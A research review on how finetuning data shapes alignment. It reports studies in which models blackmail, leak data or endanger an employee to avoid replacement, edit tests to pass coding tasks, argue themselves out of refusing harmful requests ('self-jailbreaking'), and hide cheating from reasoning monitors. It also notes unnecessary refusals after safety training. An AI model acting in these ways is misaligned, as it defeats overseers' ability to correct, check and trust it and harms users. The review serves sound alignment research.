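Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports similar results from training Gemini 3 Flash on single-turn advice from a closely related pipeline. The model improved on four safety tests unlike the training data, including a version of the blackmail test and long conversations with a deluded user. The developers consider the critique and rewrite the most important stage to get right, though they didn't isolate its effect. These results support the recipe as a whole, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of the explanations, because the developers didn't train a version of the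 model on the same advice with the reasons removed.

### Traces and documents on two Qwen models

Li and colleagues tested reasoning traces more directly. They wrote a specification about models protecting themselves and their goals. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

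They fine-tuned two Qwen models on short conversations that followed this specification, with or without reasoning traces. The version with traces imitates the SFT stage of deliberative alignment. They first trained some models on documents about the specification. In the test, the model acts as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger.

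Baines and colleagues later retested the released models. The table gives the percentage of misaligned behaviour that Li and colleagues reported, with the retest result in brackets.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 68 (67) | 54 (51) |
| SFT with traces | 48 (48) | 14 (14) |
| Documents, then SFT with traces | 5 (3) | 7 (11) |

Adding the documents made a very large difference for Qwen2.5-32B. Training on traces alone produced most of the improvement for Qwen3-32B, and adding the documents gained a further seven points, or about three in the repeat measurement.

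Training on documents and then using SFT without traces also worked better on both models than SFT with traces but no documents. A model can therefore learn the reasons from documents and apply them after training on conversations without written reasoning. Li and colleagues see this as a possible advantage for monitoring, because developers wouldn't have to train the trace directly.

They then varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen3-32B matched SFT alone using about 60 times fewer conversations when the conversations had no reasoning traces, but only about 10 times fewer when they did. The smaller saving suggests that the documents and the traces partly teach the same thing.

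On Qwen3-32B, SFT with traces caught up when given enough data, and both versions came close to zero misaligned behaviour. A harder test might still reveal a difference between them, since this one no longer could. This part of the study also used only one training run per condition. Documents that explain the specification look valuable for a developer with few suitable records, but the case for them is much weaker if the developer has tens of thousands of records with good traces.

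### Other explanations for the gains

Responses with reasons were probably better in other ways too. In the final rewrite in Anthropic's pipeline, Claude revises the response to fit the constitution, which could add an explanation but could also improve the advice itself. The drop from 19% to about 1% therefore shows the value of better responses, and the reasons may account for only part of it. The subject of the conversations clearly isn't enough to produce this improvement. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about RL. Rewarding beneficial behaviour in a small set of conversations improved alignment broadly, while rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations did not improve it significantly.

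The advice looked much less like the test than the ineffective transcripts did, so similarity to the test is a poor explanation for the advice results. But the dataset was still targeted, because Kutasov and colleagues began by describing the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action for its own interests, and asked for principles relevant to it. The user's temptation to get around the rules has the same moral structure as the model's temptation in the test. The model may have carried over a fairly specific lesson about ends and means from the advice to the test.

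Training on 3 million tokens of advice worked better than training on 30 million tokens of right actions, so having more text can't explain that result. It is harder to rule out as an explanation for the difference between 15% and 3%. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, but explained responses can be longer, so the number of tokens may still have differed.

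Li and colleagues controlled better for length by comparing three specifications with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third added enough detailed subrules to match the second in length. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted a safety policy to justify a harmful action. The table gives the percentage of responses that did this.

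| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with more subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with explanations | 2 | 0 |

The amount of training text was the same for all three specifications, so the explanations seem to have helped models interpret the rules. But both longer specifications reduced overall misalignment compared with the bare rules, so explaining a rule and spelling it out are both ways to improve it.

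A rival explanation is that training changes the model's idea of its own character. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research less often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation may treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and act as AIs do in fiction. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs, with no blackmail in them, also reduced misaligned behaviour. On this account, thoughtful explanations work because they portray a thoughtful character, and the model then acts as that character would.

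The stories also describe the characters' reasons, so they don't distinguish between the two accounts. The change of character is also incomplete. After training on the constitution, models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

The order of training could matter. In a LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a commenter worried that a model with an existing identity might merely play along with a new specification. One of the researchers replied that midtraining normally comes before the model learns what it is, but that the agentic tests used models that had already been instruction-tuned, to see whether the method would help finished products.

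A cleaner test of whether reasons matter would keep the actions and the length of the records the same but replace the explanations with irrelevant or mistaken ones, much as Yang, Huang and colleagues mismatched steps and solutions in mathematics. Baines and colleagues ran a small, related experiment with an invented shipping task. Adding stock phrases to the training responses, such as a note that the decision followed the charter, had no strong effect. These phrases name a rule without explaining it, so the result is evidence only against the idea that any mention of a reason will help.

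### When training on reasons fails

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports mostly negative results. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which fictional AIs choose well, another trained on as many documents in which they choose badly, and the third skipped this stage. The documents show what the AI chose and explain why it rejected the alternative. All three copies then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, without safety training.

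| Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions close to the documents | Good examples did best, bad examples worst |
| Conversations | Good and bad examples scored about the same, both somewhat above no documents |
| Tasks for agents | No significant difference on average |

The effect faded as the tests became less similar to the documents. On one conversation test about human well-being, the model trained on bad examples even behaved better. OpenAI suggests that the documents may make alignment a more prominent subject for the model, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly.

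These results seem to contradict Anthropic's. Kutasov and colleagues cut blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about the constitution and positive stories, and found that the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through RL. But their RL used tasks that trained the model to avoid harm, while OpenAI's RL was not meant to do that. OpenAI also used general fiction about AIs instead of the model's own specification, and did not train the model on records of right actions afterwards. Li and colleagues found that documents alone worked far less well than documents followed by SFT. Blackmail was also one of the few tests on which OpenAI's good examples beat its bad ones, so the two sets of results conflict less than they first seem to. After many weeks of failures, Google DeepMind's researchers got midtraining to help on most of their tests.

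Experiments by Baines and colleagues suggest that explanations work better with examples. In their shipping task, a model assigns crews to voyages by either following a charter of fairness rules or choosing the cheapest crew. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, documents about the charter that included worked examples raised the share of charter-following choices from 22% to 65%, while documents that only described the rules raised it to 37%.

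A few contrary records can also undo the effect. GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model, was trained on 190 million tokens about the charter and then on 8,192 records in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the records with ones that favoured the cheaper crew reduced this to 13%.

The odds formula makes this less surprising. The ambiguous records have a ratio of 1, so only the 164 others count as evidence. If each were twice as likely under the profit motive, they would multiply the odds by 2^164, a number with 50 digits, and no realistic amount of midtraining could offset that. Real training is far less extreme. In a repeat of the Qwen2.5-32B experiment, replacing 2% of the records with contrary ones raised misaligned behaviour from 6% to 31% in the model that had trained on documents,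 compared with 65% in the model that hadn't. The documents gave some protection at every proportion of contrary records that Baines and colleagues tested. But with 20% contrary records, misaligned behaviour reached 67% even with the documents, the same as in the original model.

The two versions of the shipping model were almost indistinguishable in conversation. Both recited the charter's rules, and their answers stated a preference for following rules over making a profit. In a related experiment with RL, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its traces and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. A developer could not have learned which of these models acted on their principles just by asking about them.

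## Unwanted habits learned from accepted records

Baines and colleagues added their contrary records on purpose. Bad records can also get into a dataset by accident, and even good records can have unwanted effects. The table lists three ways accepted records can teach a model something nobody chose.

| Problem | Example of an accepted record |
|---|---|
| The output is bad, but the check is too weak to catch it | A program that passes only because the model changed the test |
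| The output is good, but the trace contains bad reasoning | A trace that considers cheating, followed by an honest program |
| Nothing in the record is bad, but training on it weakens some other behaviour | A correct mathematics solution, after which the model refuses fewer harmful requests |

### Cheating that passed the check

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown number game into a small programming task. The model receives one file with the numbers and target, and another with a test. It returns both files with its solution filled in, so it can pass by solving the problem or by changing the files. Passing without a valid solution to the original problem counts as cheating.

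OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 traces, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, or roughly 190 records, o4-mini cheated. Nobody had asked it to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution.

The filter accepted these records because it ran the files that the model had returned, including any changes to the test or the problem. Such a filter can even make cheating more common in the dataset. If h is the share of attempts that pass by cheating and a is the share that pass in any way, the share of cheating among accepted records is:

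`h / a`

Almost every attempt passed here, so filtering hardly changed the share of cheating. But suppose a teacher solves 20% of a harder set of problems, cheats on 5% and fails the rest. The filter removes the failures and keeps the cheating, which then makes up 5 / 25 = 20% of the records.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with RL alone, using the same weak test as the main reward. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. Adding SFT on the accepted records before RL led to cheating in models that had not learned it from RL alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B almost never cheated at the start of RL, but their cheating rates rose to 80% to 90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. They also solved fewer problems legitimately.

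This comparison alone doesn't prove that the 190 records were responsible, because SFT also changed the models in other ways. A second run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives better evidence. When the researchers removed the cheating records before SFT and kept the same RL, cheating stayed near zero.

So few records can matter because SFT only has to make the model cheat often enough for some cheating attempts to appear during RL, which rewards them fully. Each RL update used 32 problems with eight attempts at each, or 256 attempts. By a rough calculation, a model that cheats 1% of the time produces two or three cheating attempts per update, while one that cheats 0.01% of the time produces one in about 39 updates.

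### Which models resisted, and how much cheating it took

Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, even after SFT on the same records. The cheating rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that size, architecture and pretraining all affect how much a model cheats. The training method may matter too, because they updated all the weights of the models with 3 or 4 billion parameters but trained the larger ones with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead.

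EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also found large differences between model families. After SFT on examples of cheating, OpenAI's gpt-oss models cheated on new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models, which mostly did so only when explicitly prompted to look for ways to cheat.

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether smaller models had resisted because they saw too little cheating. They made datasets of exactly 2,000 records and replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the records with cheating ones. The table gives the approximate cheating rate each model reached during RL.

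| Model | 5% cheating records | 10% or 20% cheating records |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

The share of cheating records seems to matter more than their number. The 5% dataset had only 100 cheating records, fewer than in the original dataset of 15,599 records, yet Llama-3.2-3B cheated far more after training on the 5% dataset than on the original. The 20% version needed 400 cheating records, more than the original contained, so it must have included repeated or additional ones.

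Qwen2.5-3B is a partial exception to the main finding. It cheated in about 60% of its responses after RL alone, more than in any of these runs. For a model that discovers cheating by itself, SFT on mostly honest records may do more good than harm.

SFT also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had SFT before RL, almost always changed the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with RL alone, always changed the problem.

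The habit then spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over the two stages of training. Most of these solutions copied expected answers from the tests, so the model had learned more than one trick. The percentages are approximate because a judging model identified the cheating, and its agreement with people was moderate to substantial. RL also contributed heavily. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after SFT and 17% after RL.

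### A harmless habit in a commercial model

A selector can also favour a detail that nobody meant to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined. Responses using this personality made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

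Mentions of goblins also became more common in responses without the personality prompt. OpenAI found many such mentions in the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and describes a loop in which RL rewards the habit, the model writes more responses that contain it, and SFT on those responses strengthens it. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of RL, but the loop is plausible wherever developers reuse a model's rewarded responses as SFT records.

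OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI also had to add an instruction against goblins to the prompt of its coding tool. A habit such as excessive agreement with the user would be much harder to filter out than goblins because it has no telltale word to search for.

### Honest programs with suspicious traces

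In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) tested whether training on records could increase cheating even if a perfect check had kept only those with honest outputs.

They used coding problems in which the prompt shows several test cases, one of them wrong. An honest program fails the wrong test, while a dishonest one can pass by treating that case specially. The experiment had three steps:

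1. GPT-4o-mini wrote a trace and a program for each problem. Its system prompt told it to pass the tests even if this required special treatment of the wrong ones. It cheated 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem and kept an honest one where they could. They removed any remaining cheating, which left 146 records.
3. They deleted the system prompt from the records and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them.

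The trained model cheated more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the system prompt in the records, training on the honest solutions reduced cheating.

The traces are the likely cause. Half of them mention the test cases, 32% include a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% identify a test as wrong. In one record, the problem is to find the smallest of three numbers, and one test has the wrong expected answer. The trace identifies the error and discusses adding a special case for that test, but ends with the correct method. SFT raises the probability of the whole trace, including the discussion of cheating. With the system prompt removed, the model learns to reason this way without encouragement.

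The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's records.

| Model | Cheating after training without the system prompt | Compared with keeping the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose | Higher |
| GPT-4o | Rose | Higher |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Fell from a high starting rate | Higher |
| GPT-4.1 | Fell from a high starting rate | Higher |

These results are consistent with the traces teaching a model to consider cheating while the outputs teach it to be honest. A model that already cheats a lot would learn much more from the outputs than from the traces.

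### How convincing is the experiment?

The effect is unlikely to come from cheating that the filter missed. The researchers read many of the records themselves and removed two or three dishonest programs that the judging model had passed. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the choice itself shows whether the model cheated.

Filtering can distort a dataset even when it removes every dishonest response. If it removes the problems on which cheating is most tempting, the remaining traces may discuss cheating mainly where it would be pointless. Choosing from ten attempts per problem reduces this distortion, since most problems keep an honest response. Still, a discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* notes that the training data contain only honest responses while the test allows any response, so the two differ even though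 their problems come from the same source.

The biggest gap is that no version was trained on the programs alone. If cheating still rose without the traces, their explicit discussion of tests could not be the cause. A version with rewritten traces would also help, and the researchers agree that both would be valuable.

They also report that training on honest records without the system prompt produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on dishonest ones. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the ordinary training kept the system prompt that asked for cheating. A model trained that way can learn to cheat when asked without learning to cheat at other times.

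The researchers say this mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models cheat today. It matters more as a warning about context distillation, because the deleted prompt can influence every trace even when the outputs are exactly what the developer wanted. The same thing happened, with good results, when Kutasov and colleagues deleted instructions that had encouraged ethical reasoning.

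### Traits with no visible sign in the text

Statistical patterns in the records that no reader would notice might also have carried a tendency to cheat. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the original finding that student models fine-tuned on a teacher model's number sequences or code picked up the teacher's trait even after the data were filtered.

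In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers prompt a teacher model to have a trait, such as a favourite colour, and then have it write unrelated number sequences. They fine-tune a student model on the numbers and ask it for its favourite colour. In a test with 30 colours, the student often became more likely to name the teacher's colour or a related one. A developer who tests only for the teacher's own trait could therefore miss part of the effect.

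The perfect-labels researchers tested for subliminal learning by training the other models in the table. They expected a purely subliminal effect to disappear in models that hadn't written the records, but in all four models, removing the system prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. The readable reasoning therefore probably explains at least part of the result. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the records, so subliminal learning may have added to it. All four models come from OpenAI and may be more alike than models from different developers, which weakens the test.

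*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* reports that a trait can also pass from a judging model to a student through the judge's scores. The student writes its own responses, and the judge only grades them. This can happen if the judge tends to give higher scores to responses that the student would be more likely to write if it shared the judge's preference. The researchers didn't detect any transfer from judges that had the same preference but had learned it from other data or were built on another model. The experiments used RL, but SFT on newly sampled, accepted responses pushes a model in the same direction as basic RL. A judge that selects records for SFT might therefore pass on a preference too, though this is only an inference.

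There is good reason to doubt that subliminal learning is a major danger for most datasets. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect disappeared when researchers updated all of a model's weights. With LoRA, it was strongest at an intermediate number of added weights. It also depended on details such as whether the test included the system prompt used in training. Developers can't dismiss the effect, because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune models, but it seems much less reliable than learning from a trace's explicit content.

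### Mathematics records that weaken refusals

Ren and colleagues found that training on mathematics traces made a base model more willing to help with harmful requests. The base model had no dedicated safety training, so the change could not have come from losing it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied reasoning models trained from models that usually refused harmful requests.

Researchers tested models from several families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The starting models gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time. After training on mathematics, science or code, the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. Some were trained with only SFT, some with only RL and some with both, so the problem isn't specific to SFT.

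Yong and Bach call it "self-jailbreaking" when a model argues itself out of refusing in its reasoning trace, without any trick by the user. For example, a model notes that card theft is a serious crime, then supposes, with no support in the request, that the user may be a security professional, and helps. In other traces, the model treats the request as fiction or looks for a legal exception.

The models could still identify harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked three of them to classify the requests, the three labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking traces, the model also identified the request as harmful or illegal.

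The models did not simply copy these excuses either. The 1,000 records used to train s1.1 contained none of the common phrases that Yong and Bach looked for, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", so an inspection of the dataset would have found nothing to remove.

To study the cause, Yong and Bach identified two directions in the internal activity of the Qwen model from which the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 was trained. One tracks a model's readiness to comply, and the other tracks how harmful it rates a request. They then measured both in s1.1. They paused its traces at a self-jailbreaking sentence and had s1.1 rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. The table compares how the original and rewritten sentences changed the two measures, averaged over 102 examples.

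| Next sentence in the trace | Readiness to comply | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking sentence | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten sentence | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Everything before the sentence was the same, so this is good evidence that the excuse itself changes the model's internal state. Artificially increasing perceived harm after an excuse also brought back refusals. These results add to the evidence that traces affect decisions, and they could explain why the models tested by Jiang, Xu and colleagues became safer when forced to start with an empty trace.

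Self-jailbreaking appeared in only 20% to 60% of the unsafe responses, depending on the model, so it explains only part of the problem. The training had also made s1.1 more inclined to comply even before it wrote any trace. The safety tests fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens, which may have affected the rates, since Jiang and colleagues found that longer thinking made models safer.

### Repair with 50 safety records

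Yong and Bach then added 50 records from STAR-1 to the 1,000 records for s1.1 and retrained the same Qwen model from the start. Less than 5% of the new dataset dealt with safety. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its performance in mathematics and science.

The repair requires few resources and is clearly useful, but these safety tests contain only harmful requests, so they don't penalise unnecessary refusals. Such refusals are a known weakness of models trained on STAR-1.

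About 37% of the repaired model's safe responses still had self-jailbreaking in the trace, followed by a refusal. Yong and Bach attribute the better outputs to the model being less ready to comply. If a developer kept the model's safe responses as new SFT records, a check of the output alone would accept all of them, even though more than a third would contain reasoning in favour of helping. The perfect-labels experiment suggests that training on these records could be risky, though neither study tested this.

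### Checking the true goal

The simplest remedy for cheating records is a better check. In Countdown-Code, a program can check the answer against the original numbers and target instead of running the returned test. Khalifa and colleagues compared this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with remedies applied during RL. Every remedy brought cheating below 20%, but their effects on honest success varied widely.

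| Remedy | Problems solved honestly |
|---|---|
| Remove cheating records before SFT | About 78%, the highest |
| Penalise cheating during RL | Recovered and kept improving |
| Mild warning against cheating in the prompt | About 40% |
| Strict warning in the prompt | Fell to zero |
| Permission to cheat in the training prompt | Fell at first, then partly recovered |

Filtering requires a perfect check, but only once on a fixed dataset, while the penalty requires a detector throughout RL. In this game the detector is simple, because all cheating involves changing a file, and software can find the change by comparing files. The penalty also reduced cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%.

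Few real tasks have a check this good. A developer can at least keep the test files out of the model's reach, or run an untouched copy of them when selecting records. Either step would stop the cheating described here, but neither would catch a program that passes the visible tests and fails on other cases. No check of the output would have helped with the honest programs or the mathematics records.

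### Judging and rewriting the trace

Judging the trace could catch some of what an output check misses. In a published example from Countdown-Code, the trained model's trace contains an explicit plan to change the test because it can't find a solution. A judge could easily reject a record like that. In the perfect-labels dataset, the most obvious filter would remove traces containing a stated intention to pass the tests, which make up about a third of the records. The researchers discussed this filter but did not report testing it.

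Such a filter would need some care, because a trace that considers cheating might teach a useful lesson if it explicitly rejects the idea, but perhaps not if it merely drifts away from it. Removing every mention of tests would also remove examples of good programming practice. If developers reuse the judge as a reward in RL, the model may learn to hide its intentions. Khalifa and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which a model under strong RL pressure kept cheating but concealed this in its reasoning.

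Rewriting the trace would avoid discarding the record, but there is little evidence that it removes the unwanted habit. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) studied whether a student model can pick up a trait from paraphrases that keep the meaning of the text. Two of five animal preferences passed strongly to the student despite filtering, two passed weakly and one showed no significant effect. Rewording alone is therefore not a reliable way to remove a trait, and the model that does the rewording may add its own.

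These paraphrases provide little evidence about rewriting traces to delete the suspicious reasoning, which is a different remedy. Such rewriting can also make traces less useful for training, since student models learned much less from mathematics traces that Claude had heavily compressed. Small edits to the suspicious steps would probably be safer than rewriting whole traces.

### Changing the training prompt

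Inoculation prompting leaves the bad output in the record and changes the prompt to ask for it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on programs that cheated on a visible test. They added an instruction to each training prompt to write a program that passes only that test, then left it out when they used the model.

All four versions of the instruction reduced cheating compared with ordinary SFT. With two of them, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though every training program cheated. It could still learn from those programs how to answer a request and write valid code.

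The loss may explain this. SFT pushes up a token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose the first token of a cheating step has a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary prompt and 0.9 after a prompt that asks for cheating. The push is 0.99 with the ordinary prompt but only 0.1 with the other, so training on the prompt that asks for cheating does less to make cheating the model's default. Deleting a prompt that encouraged cheating, as in the perfect-labels experiment, makes the push stronger.

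In three other settings, and with a second model on the coding task, instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But the instructions also worked on the Qwen base model, which didn't cheat in response to any of them before training, so the explanation is incomplete. The method is also sensitive to wording. In a test on excessive agreement with users, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one instruction much less effective.

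Developers rarely know exactly which records are bad, so it also matters how the instructions affect training on good ones. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they added the instructions to clean data, although the model followed other instructions less well in one of the two settings where they measured this.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show a more serious limit of inoculation. They studied models that learn a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and then behave badly in many unrelated ways. Inoculation prevented the unrelated bad behaviour on ordinary questions, but it came back when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning. Training on records with reasoning traces, or on records written by the student, reduced the problem but did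 not eliminate it.

Diluting bad records with good ones had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them general questions, with and without a request to format the answer like the code. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Model and share of insecure code | Ordinary format | Code-like format |
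|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Further training on as many as 10,000 good conversations didn't remove the conditional behaviour either. These datasets contained far more bad records than most developers would let through, though some misalignment remained with only 5% insecure code. The 50 safety records that repaired s1.1 might have a similar limit, since in their main tests Yong and Bach didn't look for prompts that bring back the old behaviour. A developer who finds bad records in a dataset can write such prompts based on the records' topics and formats, and test the model on them after any repair.
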